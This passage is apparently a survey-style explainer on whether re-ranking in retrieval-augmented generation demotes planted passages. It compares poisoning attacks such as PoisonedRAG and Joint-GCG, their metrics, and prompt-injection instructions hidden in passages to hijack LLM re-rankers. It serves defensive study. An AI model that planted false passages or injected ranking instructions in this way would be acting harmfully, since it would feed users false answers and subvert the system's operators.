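# Re-ranking retrieved passages to demote planted content

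## What is re-ranking, and how can a planted passage reach the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or a crawl of the web. A fast search first picks out passages that seem relevant to the question. In many systems, a slower, more careful scorer then reorders them so that only the best few reach the model. This second step is called re-ranking. Engineers added it to improve answers, but it can also keep out planted passages. Anyone who can add text to the collection can try to get it in front of the model, but a passage that the scorer places low enough never gets there. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat re-ranking as a separate line of defence in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, their survey of attacks on RAG.

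### From document to answer

For example, a pump manufacturer might run such a system over its manuals, and a customer might ask how long the warranty on a certain model lasts.

Before the customer types anything, software splits every document into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and to give to the language model a few at a time. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words. From then on, the system works only with these passages. The same software splits an attacker's document, and Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that the cut may fall in the middle of the text meant to mislead.

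The dense retriever comes next. It uses one neural network, called an encoder, to turn each passage into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues) and a second encoder to turn the question into another vector. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

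Training moves the vector of a question closer to the vectors of passages that answer it. The retriever can therefore match "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage, which a keyword search would miss. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, the retriever put a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions. BM25, the standard keyword method, did so for 59.1%.

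Because $E_P(p)$ does not depend on $q$, the system can compute every passage vector once and store it. For the 21 million Wikipedia passages, this took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the search index took another 8.5 hours. The retriever then handled 995 questions a second, returning 100 passages for each. The drawback is that each passage has only one vector, fixed in advance, for every possible question. Researchers call this design a bi-encoder.

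A cross-encoder drops that restriction. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, joined the question and the passage into a single text of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), fed it to the language model BERT, and trained the model to output one number, the probability that the passage is relevant:

$$s = f(q, p)$$

Inside the model, every word of the question can interact with every word of the passage, so the model may be able to detect that a paragraph about warranties concerns a different pump. On MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, Nogueira and Cho scored each query by the position of the first relevant passage: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 if no relevant passage was in the top ten. The average rose from 0.167 with BM25 alone to 0.365 when the largest cross-encoder re-ranked BM25's results.

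But $f$ can't be separated into one part that depends only on the question and another that depends only on the passage, so nothing can be computed and stored in advance, and the model has to run on every passage again for each new question. *Once is Enough* (2022) timed both designs with about a thousand candidates per query and reported 7.2 milliseconds with stored vectors and 949.4 with a cross-encoder. The difference is much larger for a whole collection. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) estimates that comparing one new question with the 40 million on the website Quora would take more than 50 hours with a cross-encoder, and a few milliseconds with stored vectors and a good index.

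So systems use both a retriever and a re-ranker. The retriever returns a candidate pool of $n$ passages, the re-ranker scores each one, and the $k$ highest-scoring passages ($k$ is called the cutoff) go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer.

$$\mathrm{context}(q) = \mathrm{Top}_k \text{ by } f \text{ of } \big(\mathrm{Top}_n \text{ by } \mathrm{sim} \text{ of the collection}\big)$$

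Nogueira and Cho envisioned cutting about a thousand candidates to ten or fifty. More recent pools are often much smaller. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used 32, 64 and 128 candidates and kept between 8 and 24. The re-ranker can be a cross-encoder or an LLM re-ranker, which is a large language model prompted to order passages by relevance.

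A re-ranker can only reorder the passages the retriever gives it, so *Re3Rank* (2026) measures a re-ranker's recall only over the relevant passages already in the pool. If the retriever misses the manual's page on warranties, the re-ranker can't recover it. If the pool is no larger than the cutoff, re-ranking excludes nothing.

### The attacker's position

The attacker in this literature has fairly limited powers. Nie and colleagues describe someone who can insert or modify a limited number of documents but cannot change the retriever, the re-ranker, the generator or what users ask. Many people could do this. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) mention editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a website that a crawler will pick up, and working inside the company that owns the collection. They cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's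 documents. A planted passage is any text that enters the collection in this way and is meant to change the system's answers.

Attackers differ more in what they know. In the black-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it. In their white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic whenever the system uses a public model. Re-rankers are often public too. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* and the physics-paper search system in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) both re-rank with the same small cross-encoder, which was trained on MS MARCO and is free to download. An adaptive attack, which is prepared with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test than an attack written for the retriever alone.

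Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish attackers who want a particular wrong answer to a particular question from those who want the system to refuse to answer, either generally or when a certain phrase appears. The pump case is the first kind, a targeted attack, because the manual gives the warranty as two years and the attacker wants the system to answer five.

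A planted passage must pass three steps to reach the answer. The retriever must put it in the pool, it must still be above the cutoff after re-ranking, and the generator must use its claim over the other content in the context. Failure at any step stops the attack, and re-ranking acts on the second.

### Counting hits and successes

Suppose the pool for the warranty question holds ten passages, the cutoff is five, and the retriever has placed one planted passage at rank 2. If the re-ranker moves it down to rank 4, the generator still receives it. The re-ranker would have to move it to rank 6 or lower to keep it out. An average fall in rank is therefore not very informative on its own, because a drop of two places excludes a planted passage that starts at rank 4 but not one that starts at rank 2.

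Such movements do not change the standard measure, the hit rate at k, which is the share of attacked queries with at least one planted passage among the top k. If an attacker targets 100 questions and 40 of them have planted text in the top five, the hit rate at 5 is 40%. The table shows how individual queries count, with a pool of ten passages and a cutoff of five.

| Planted passages after re-ranking | Planted share of the context | Hit at 5? |
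|---|---|---|
| One, at rank 2 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| One, at rank 4 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| One, at rank 6 | 0 of 5 | No |
| Five, at ranks 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Five, at ranks 1 to 5 | 5 of 5 | Yes |

The bottom row is far worse than the top one because the generator has no honest passage to read, yet both rows have the same hit rate. Reporting only hit rates can therefore hide the benefit of a re-ranker that removes some of the planted passages. It can also make an attack that gets one planted passage retrieved look the same as one that replaces every honest passage.

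If $m$ of the $n$ passages in the pool are planted, only $n - m$ clean ones can fill the $k$ places, so even a perfect re-ranker lets through at least $k - (n - m)$ planted passages whenever that number is positive. With a pool of ten and a cutoff of five, it can keep out all the planted passages if there are five, but at least one gets through if there are six. A bigger pool gives the re-ranker more clean passages to promote, but it requires one more model run for each added passage and also lets in planted passages that the retriever ranked lower.

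A planted passage can be retrieved without producing a wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of attacked queries for which the generator gives the attacker's chosen answer, and it depends on how researchers decide that an answer counts. Zou and colleagues check whether the chosen answer appears as a string in the output. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, also uses a second language model to judge whether the output endorses the answer. In Qian's attack on Natural Questions, with one planted document per query, that document reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries, while the judge found the chosen answer endorsed for 57.5%.

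Both rates would be zero for a system that threw away everything it retrieved, so an evaluation also needs to measure the harm a defence does. For a defence that flags text as planted, the false positive rate is the share of clean passages or contexts that it flags. Clean accuracy is how often the defended system answers correctly when nobody has planted anything. It is the more natural measure for a re-ranker that flags nothing and only moves a good passage down to rank 6. Researchers often do not report this harm. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the setting the defence would actually use.

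### Two early attacks

The attack in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) aims only to get text retrieved. The attacker has full access to the retriever and a sample of typical questions, and tries to create a small set of passages that will be retrieved for unseen questions. When fifty passages were prepared with questions from Natural Questions, at least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a collection of financial documents. Zhong and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but it is the hit rate at 20, so it isn't comparable with a success rate that counts answers.

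That headline result also comes from one retriever, Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text. On Natural Questions, a single planted passage reached Contriever's top 20 for 84.2% of queries. With fifty planted passages, the figure was 18.8% for a version of the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues. Passages made for one model rarely worked against another, with success rates below 0.5% even between closely related models. The text was also visibly unnatural, and Zhong and colleagues thought simple defences could exploit this.

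PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, targeted the generator as well as the retriever. Each planted passage had to satisfy a retrieval condition (the retriever returns it for the target question) and a generation condition (a language model given only that passage produces the attacker's answer). For each target question, the attacker added five passages to a collection of millions. The system retrieved the five most similar passages and passed them directly to the generator. In the black-box setting, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and 100 target questions from each dataset, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and 91% on MS MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of those questions correctly.

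Comparisons in the same paper show why an attacker needs both conditions. Zou and colleagues ran Zhong and colleagues' retrieval-only attack on Natural Questions. Its passages filled 99% of the places in the context but produced the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Text written only to persuade filled 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

The 97% figure made PoisonedRAG the attack that defences are usually tested against, but it was measured with five planted passages and a cutoff of five. This is the bottom row of the table above, where the generator sees only planted passages if retrieval goes well for the attacker. Zou and colleagues found that success fell once the cutoff exceeded five and clean passages began to appear in the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the attack works only when planted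 passages outnumber those with the correct answer.

Later measurements were lower. Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade the answers and got 62% for the black-box version on Natural Questions. When they added more passages with correct answers to the collection, success dropped to 11% with a moderate addition and 3% with a large one. Qian allowed one planted passage per query, used a stricter judge and a smaller collection, and got 48.2%. These set-ups differ in too many ways to say how much each change contributed. Planted passages are still a danger, as Kumar and Sahaym list several later attacks that need only one passage per question. But when a defence brings PoisonedRAG down from 97%, that starting figure was high in large part because few passages with correct answers competed with the planted ones.

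### Relevance, manipulation and truth

A re-ranker scores each passage, and whether the score helps against planted text depends on what it measures. It could measure how relevant the passage is to the question, whether someone has manipulated it, or whether its claims are true. These measures are easy to confuse, but in practice a passage can do well on one and badly on another.

Ordinary re-rankers measure relevance. Nogueira and Cho trained their model to give high scores to passages that human annotators had marked as relevant and low scores to the rest, and nobody asked the annotators to look for forgeries. Newer designs still measure relevance. *CAR* (2026) reviews trained cross-encoders and prompted language models, and concludes that they score passages in different ways but all aim to measure how relevant a passage is to the query.

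By that standard, a planted passage about the pump's warranty does very well. It is on topic and answers the question outright, which re-rankers favour, according to Nie and colleagues. When Zou and colleagues tested HotpotQA, text written only to persuade, with no effort to attract the retriever, still took 99% of the places in the context, since a convincing false answer to a question is also about that question. An ordinary re-ranker may still demote many planted passages, because attackers who write for a dense retriever often produce poor answers, but an attacker can try to fix that weakness.

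Ranking by relevance can fail even without an attacker. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested re-rankers on questions that contain a user's misconception and measured how well they found the passage that would correct it. A re-ranker built for this task had a top-five recall of 77.8%, compared with 66.8% for a conventional one. The conventional re-ranker tended to score passages higher when they matched the mistaken framing.

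Signs of manipulation include garbled wording, several near-copies of one text, and a passage that fits a single question suspiciously well. Zhong and colleagues' passages showed such signs, but fluent passages show far fewer. When Kumar and Sahaym filtered PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model, the filter missed every one.

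A detector can also rely heavily on how one research team assembled its test passages. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a published filter called RAGuard and measured how often it scored a planted passage as more suspicious than a clean one. The filter scored 0.953, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they removed only one recurring feature that the PoisonedRAG attack's code had left in its passages, the score fell to 0.758, and the share of planted passages the filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. The retriever still returned 93% of the altered passages for their target questions.

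Manipulated text is not always false. For example, a dealer can manipulate a product page by rewriting it to outrank its rivals while keeping it accurate. Text can also be wrong without anyone having manipulated it, as when an old manual gives last year's warranty terms.

Truth is the hardest of these properties to score because the question and the passage are not enough to establish it. A scorer can't tell from the words "five years" that the right answer is two. Chen, Long and colleagues (2025) built a test for this problem in *SciRerankBench*. They replaced key facts in relevant scientific passages with plausible false ones, then mixed ten of these altered passages with ninety ordinary candidates for each question. Human raters gave the altered passages 4.94 out of 5 for fluency and 1.17 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A scorer that reads only the question and one passage can check such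 a text only against facts it learned in training. Kumar and Sahaym exclude fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources from the scope of their work.

Scoring truth more directly requires outside evidence. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, reorder social media feeds by credibility, which they define as the probability that a random human rater would judge a post not to be misleading. They estimate it using Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by users of X, and a language model that compares the post with retrieved news articles. The score does not use a user query. This approach requires that people have already checked the claim, or that there is a second collection to check it against. An attacker who can add passages to the original collection may also be able to add them to the second.

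## How much does an ordinary cross-encoder demote planted passages?

The results of two 2026 papers seem to differ widely. Nie and colleagues tested published attacks that succeeded 84% to 96% of the time when the retriever passed its results straight to the generator. The same attacks succeeded only 12% to 37% of the time when the system also split documents into chunks and re-ranked them. When Qian added a small cross-encoder after a retriever, one attack's success rate fell only from 57.5% to 46.8%. The attacker had not prepared for the re-ranker in either case.

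Ordinary re-ranking stops most known attacks if Nie and colleagues' figures are typical, but about one in five otherwise successful attacks if Qian's are. The biggest of several differences between the experiments is that Nie and colleagues changed two parts of the system at once, so their drop in attack success doesn't measure the effect of the re-ranker alone.

### Chunking and re-ranking together

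Nie and colleagues tested two black-box attacks, The RAG Paradox and the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, along with Joint-GCG, which is tuned to both the retriever and the generator. With GPT-4o answering Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88.2% to 13.3%, The RAG Paradox's from 90.2% to 15.1%, and Joint-GCG's from 94.3% to 32.2%. The pattern was similar on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and with five other generators. With no attack, GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions was only slightly lower with the full pipeline (45.1%) than with the retriever alone (46.2%).

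Chunking can weaken an attack before any re-ranker runs. Suppose an attacker writes a long page about the pump, and the page as a whole has a vector close to that of the warranty question. The software then cuts the page up. One chunk may name the model and another may contain the false "five years", and neither chunk has to be close to the question by itself. Nie and colleagues measure this loss with what they call the signal retention rate:

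$$\mathrm{SRR}(\phi, D, q) = \frac{\max_{c \,\in\, \phi(D)} s_r(q, c)}{s_r(q, D)}$$

Here $D$ is the planted document, $q$ is the question, $\phi(D)$ is the set of chunks the software makes from $D$, and $s_r$ is the retriever's similarity score. The rate is the best chunk's score divided by the uncut document's score. If the page about the pump scored 0.80 and its best chunk scored 0.24, the rate would be 0.3.

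Nie and colleagues calculated the rate for 100 documents on Natural Questions. With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.343 for The RAG Paradox and 0.297 for Joint-GCG. They estimate that a chunk needs a rate of about 0.70 to survive re-ranking reliably, and every document from these three attacks fell below that.

Although they use the threshold to predict what survives re-ranking, the formula contains no re-ranker score. It measures how much of the retriever's similarity score remains after chunking. A chunk that keeps only a third of that score may well drop out of the candidate pool before the re-ranker scores it.

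The loss also depends heavily on chunk size. The medians fell by about 0.39 when chunks shrank from 512 to 128 characters, so they were near 0.7 at 512. A document that fits into one chunk has a rate of exactly 1, so more than half of these documents must have been longer than 512 characters. Planted passages are often shorter. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG passages in *Through the Stealth Lens* that averaged 369 characters on Natural Questions, and a passage of that length would fit in one 512-character chunk.

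Chunking probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Nie and colleagues' main results seem to come from 512-character chunks, because their own attack's 92.2% with GPT-4o is close to its results at that size and well above its results at 128. At 512 characters, about half of the PoisonedRAG documents would have reached the 0.70 threshold, but PoisonedRAG succeeded only 13.3% of the time.

Variants of the paper's own attack come closest to separating the effect of chunking from that of re-ranking. Text tuned only to the retriever succeeded 14.2% of the time against the full pipeline, while text that also held together within each chunk, but was not tuned to the re-ranker, succeeded 55.8% of the time. Adapting the text to chunking therefore recovered much of the lost success, but not all.

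### The re-ranker on its own

Qian planted one document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions in a collection of 361,000 passages. Each planted document was about as long as an ordinary passage, and chunking played no part in the comparison. The re-ranker was MiniLM-L6-v2, a cross-encoder with 22 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Qian also tried hybrid search, which adds keyword scores to the dense retriever's scores.

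| System | Hit rate at 5 | Hit rate at 10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense retriever and re-ranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid search and re-ranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Qian's main measure is the hit rate at 10, but the standard set-up gives the generator five passages, so the hit rate at 5 is more relevant to the answer. Dividing the attack success rate by the hit rate at 5 gives between 75% and 77% in every row. When a planted document reached the generator, the generator gave the attacker's answer about three times in four, whichever system had let the document through. The re-ranker therefore helped only by keeping planted documents out.

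A second experiment gives similar results. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) planted one passage per question and used Contriever as the retriever. Without a defence, the generator received Contriever's top five passages. With a re-ranker, it received five chosen from Contriever's top ten. They did not add a chunking step. They tested the public model BGE-reranker and HLATR, which scores the candidates as a list rather than one at a time. They used 100 questions from each dataset, repeated the test with three random seeds, and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the output.

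The table shows attack success rates with GPT-3.5 as the generator. In the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker tunes part of the planted text to the retriever.

| Attack and dataset | No re-ranker | HLATR | BGE-reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, Natural Questions | 55.7% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, HotpotQA | 59.0% | 62.3% | 56.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, MS MARCO | 46.5% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
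| PoisonedRAG, white-box, Natural Questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box, HotpotQA | 62.0% | 60.7% | 56.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box, MS MARCO | 42.5% | 31.3% | 27.3% |

BGE-reranker lowered the attack success rate by between 2 and 15 percentage points. Against black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it lowered the rate by 9 points, whereas Nie and colleagues' full pipeline lowered it by 75. Nie and colleagues also used a BGE re-ranker, along with one called MonoT5, so an unusually good re-ranker is unlikely to explain the gap.

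HLATR made black-box PoisonedRAG slightly more successful on HotpotQA. This can happen because a re-ranker draws from more passages than the generator would otherwise receive. If the retriever ranks a planted passage seventh, a cutoff of five excludes it when there is no re-ranker, but a re-ranker can move it into the top five. The change in success rate is therefore the net effect of the attacks the re-ranker prevents and the ones it introduces.

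Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences can produce the attacker's answer in cases where the undefended system did not, and they argue that evaluations should count these cases separately.

Re-ranking did better against planted passages that contain an instruction to the generator instead of a false statement. In Zheng and colleagues' test, BGE-reranker reduced the success of such passages from 98% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 88% to 43% on MS MARCO, but only from 100% to 98% on HotpotQA. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), by contrast, an LLM re-ranker moved the attacked document up the ranking, on average, for each of the seven attacks tested.

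BGE-reranker also improved answers when nothing was planted, which may make even a modest defence worth having. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 58.6% to 64.7% on Natural Questions, from 64.3% to 68.0% on HotpotQA and from 76.0% to 78.3% on MS MARCO. Many systems already use a re-ranker to improve ordinary answers, so they get whatever protection it gives without adding anything.

The other evidence is mixed. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that re-ranking can strongly reduce the success of earlier attacks. But its new attack, designed with re-ranking in mind, remains dangerous with a single planted document. In the two experiments that added a re-ranker without chunking, however, the success rate of attacks that worked by stating a false answer usually fell by only around 10 percentage points, and sometimes hardly at all.

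### Fluency, competition and judging

The effect may have been smaller in Qian's experiment because the planted text was fluent. Its average perplexity was 32.4, compared with 28.4 for ordinary passages, 156.3 for Joint-GCG and 847.2 for Zhong and colleagues' retrieval-only attack. A re-ranker trained on normal prose might be better at demoting the more awkward texts.

But fluency can't account for Nie and colleagues' results. The two attacks that lost the most in their pipeline were PoisonedRAG and The RAG Paradox, whose passages often look natural to human readers, according to Choudhary and colleagues. Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter also missed every PoisonedRAG passage in their test. But Qian measured a perplexity of 412.6 for a reimplementation of PoisonedRAG, so texts under that name vary a lot in quality. Joint-GCG, the attack tuned most heavily to particular models, held up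 best in Nie and colleagues' pipeline.

Zheng and colleagues' table allows a more direct comparison because it covers the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG with the same re-ranker and datasets. On all three datasets, BGE-reranker took about 3 points more off the white-box version, which is tuned to the retriever, than off the black-box version. Tuned text does seem easier to demote, but 3 points is a small part of the gap between Nie and colleagues' results and the others.

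The number of planted passages probably matters more. Qian used one per question, as did Zheng and colleagues, while Nie and colleagues say only that their attacker could plant a limited number of documents. When Zheng and colleagues tried the original PoisonedRAG set-up, with five planted passages and a context that held five passages, the attack succeeded every time. With one planted passage, the success rate on Natural Questions was 55.7%. In Qian's experiment without a re-ranker, going from one to three planted documents raised the hit rate at 10 from 84.6% to 94.3% and the success rate from 57.5% to 69.2%.

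When planted text fills the whole context, letting in a few honest passages can sharply lower the attack's success rate, even if the re-ranker is not good at telling planted text from honest text. But extra planted passages also give the attacker more chances to get one past the re-ranker. More planted passages would therefore help explain why Nie and colleagues' starting rates were so high, but not necessarily why their final rates were so low.

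The papers also count successes differently. The undefended attack's success rate was 57.5% under Qian's stricter judge and 68.9% under string matching. For Joint-GCG, the rates were 62.8% and 78.4%.

Nie and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output matches the attacker's answer, and their criterion for a match must be fairly lenient. Under PoisonedRAG with the retriever alone, GPT-4o's output contained the correct answer for 32.6% of the questions and matched the attacker's answer for 88.2%. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the outputs must have counted towards both figures. An output that mentions both answers, perhaps to say that the sources disagree, is a much weaker result for the attacker than one that states the false answer as fact. Dahal and Xiong found that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

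### Larger re-rankers and hybrid search

If a small re-ranker is too weak, a defender can try a larger one. Qian compared three re-rankers on the same planted documents. The hit rate at 10 was 73.2% with the 22-million-parameter model, 68.9% with a 33-million-parameter model from the same family, and 68.4% with MonoT5-base, which has 220 million parameters.

Most of the improvement came from the first step up in size, which added little compute. Going from 33 million to 220 million parameters gained half a point, which is well within the margin of error (Qian's 95% confidence interval for the undefended hit rate runs from 83.2% to 86.0%). MonoT5 also has a different design from the other two, so this isn't a pure test of size. All three models are small, so the comparison doesn't show how a re-ranker with billions of parameters would do. But it gives little reason to think a somewhat larger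 model of the same general kind would solve the problem, and larger models are slower.

Hybrid search changes the pool before the re-ranker sees it. It combines the dense retriever's similarity score with BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare words. The two scores have different scales, so the system has to make them comparable. The method in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the results for each question, and then takes a weighted average:

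$$s(q,p) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,p) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,p)$$

In this formula, $\hat{v}$ is the rescaled vector similarity and $\hat{b}$ is the rescaled BM25 score. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives a pure dense search, and the hybrid versions in *Semantic Chameleon* set it to 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Rescaling matters for security tests because raw BM25 scores have no upper limit and can outweigh the vector similarity. An attack on the embedding would then fail however well it was made, and the defence would look better than a balanced hybrid would.

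In Qian's experiment, hybrid search alone lowered the hit rate at 10 by 5.4 points, and the small re-ranker alone lowered it by 11.4. Together they lowered it by 17.3, slightly more than the sum. This suggests that keyword scores and the cross-encoder demoted largely different documents, which is plausible because text tuned to an embedding may have the right vector without sharing many of the question's rarer words. The combination still left a planted document in the top ten for about two-thirds of the questions. BM25 can also raise the rank of a planted passage that does share the question's words.

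### Why reading the question and passage together helps, and where it fails

A dense retriever reduces each passage to one fixed vector, so to get a passage retrieved, an attacker only needs its vector to be close to the question's. Very different texts, some barely readable, can have nearly the same vector.

The cross-encoder has no such vector for an attacker to target. It is unlikely to give a high score to a text that has the right vector but doesn't mention how long the warranty lasts. Nie and colleagues see this mismatch between how the retriever and the re-ranker score passages as one of the two main reasons existing attacks fail in their pipeline, along with chunking.

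Joint reading may not be the only cause of the demotion, though. The cross-encoder is also a different model from the one the attacker tuned the text to, and other models can have a similar effect. Qian tested the documents made for Contriever against five other retrievers. The hit rate at 10 fell from 84.6% to between 57.2% and 72.8%, a drop at least as large as the small re-ranker's.

The comparison isn't exact, because a new retriever searches the whole collection while a re-ranker only reorders passages that Contriever has already picked. But it suggests that a good part of the protection comes from using a second model that the attacker didn't expect. That part is fragile, since many re-rankers are public and an attacker may guess which one a system uses.

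Under either explanation, a cross-encoder gives no protection against a fluent passage that answers the question falsely. The genuine manual and the planted page both name the right pump and answer the question. They differ only in the number of years they give for the warranty, and a cross-encoder is unlikely to have learned the warranty terms of one company's pump in training.

Chen and colleagues' altered scientific passages pose the same problem. Human raters scored them 4.75 out of 5 for how likely they were to mislead a model into a wrong answer.

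A planted passage can look more relevant than the honest ones. The manual may give the warranty period halfway down a page of conditions, while the attacker can state it in one clear sentence. Choudhary and colleagues write that planted passages consistently get high relevance scores for this reason, and that standard re-ranking offers no defence. The second claim is too strong given the results from Qian and from Zheng and colleagues, but an unusual experiment by Choudhary and colleagues supports the first. They ranked the retrieved passages by relevance and then discarded the top one, on the theory that it was the most likely to be planted.

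Discarding the passage that a T5-based re-ranker placed first cut the success rate of the attack in The RAG Paradox from 35.0% to 7.0% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and from 24.2% to 13.0% on Natural Questions. The test used one planted passage among ten, with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral as the generator. Discarding an honest passage would not have lowered the success rate, so the re-ranker must often have ranked the planted one first. This is a poor general defence, because the system loses its most relevant passage whenever there is no attack.

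The same reasoning may explain why BGE-reranker took only 2.4 points off black-box PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA. Each genuine passage for those questions contains only part of the answer, while a planted passage can state a complete false answer by itself. A re-ranker that scores each passage separately will tend to rate the planted one as the better match.

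## Do re-rankers built on large language models help, or open a new way in?

Unlike a cross-encoder, an LLM re-ranker usually reads several passages together. It is also larger and trained on far more text, so it might detect problems that a small cross-encoder misses. But its instructions and the passages are all ordinary text in the same prompt, so an attacker can try to give it instructions by writing them into a passage.

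The results so far are mixed. In the product-search tests of *Can It Reach the Generator?*, a pipeline with an LLM re-ranker roughly halved the success of one attack but made two others much more successful, compared with giving the products straight to the generator.

### How an LLM re-ranker orders passages

The prompt for an LLM re-ranker contains the user's question, one or more passages and a request for a judgement. Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compare four kinds of request. In the simplest, pointwise ranking, the model judges whether a single passage answers the question, and the system then sorts the passages by the probability of a "yes". This requires access to the model's word probabilities, so Podolak and colleagues consider it unsuitable for closed models such as GPT-4.

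The other three formats compare passages. In pairwise ranking, the model gets two passages and names the more relevant one. Ten passages form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so systems often use a sorting algorithm that skips most comparisons. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best passage from a small group, and a sorting algorithm combines the picks. In listwise ranking, the model gets a numbered list and writes the numbers in order of relevance.

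A long list of passages may not fit into one prompt. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) handles this with a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list. With eight passages, a window of four and a step of two, the model first reorders positions 5 to 8, then 3 to 6, then 1 to 4. Because the windows overlap, a good passage at the bottom can rise to the top, and so can a planted one if the model ranks it first in every window.

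Re-ranking with large language models is slow. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods with 100 candidates per query on one H100 graphics processor, averaging over nine models. Setwise ranking in groups of three needed about 123 model calls and 24 seconds to find the top ten. The paper's own method puts all the remaining candidates in each prompt and removes the best and the worst each time. It ranked the whole pool in 50 calls, but took 42 seconds because the prompts were much longer.

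### When a passage contains an instruction

A language model receives the designer's request, the question and the passages as one sequence of tokens, and developers have trained it to follow instructions in a prompt. If a passage contains ranking instructions, the model may follow those too, which is called prompt injection. A planted passage could then rank first for the warranty question even if it contains nothing about warranties.

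Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, found that short inserted instructions could take over the ranking decisions of many language models, and that more capable models were more susceptible.

A cross-encoder is not given a written request, so an attacker has none to override. Instructions aimed at a language model are mostly off-topic text to a cross-encoder, so they tend to lower a passage's score. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), score-only re-rankers placed passages in the top five 99.9% of the time, but only about two-thirds of the time once the passages carried explicit instructions. One of those re-rankers, Qwen3-Reranker, is itself built on a language model. This suggests that vulnerability to injected instructions depends more on how a system uses the model than on the kind of model.

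The distinction isn't perfectly clean, though. MonoT5, which the previous section counted among the cross-encoders, places the question and passage in a fixed template and scores the passage by the probability of a particular next word. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) added words from that template to documents. One such addition raised documents by 64 places on average in a list of 1,000 with the base-sized monoT5, but the same kind of addition lowered them by 4 with the 3-billion-parameter version. Cross-encoders without a template were also affected, but less.

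LLMs do have an advantage against cruder tricks. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) put the user's query at the start of random, unrelated passages. A small cross-encoder ranked these passages in its top five 37% of the time, and 51% of the time when the query appeared three times. GPT-4o, which graded relevance from 0 to 3, never gave any of them more than a 1.

But GPT-4o did much worse when Tamber and Lin inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. It gave 98% of those passages a 2 or a 3, and 53% a 3, the top grade. A 2 may be fair for a passage that is still mostly relevant, but a 3 is harder to justify. An attacker could use such a passage to get other content past the re-ranker.

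*Led to Mislead* (2026) likewise found an LLM re-ranker harder to move than encoder-based ones, but its attack still worked on it.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

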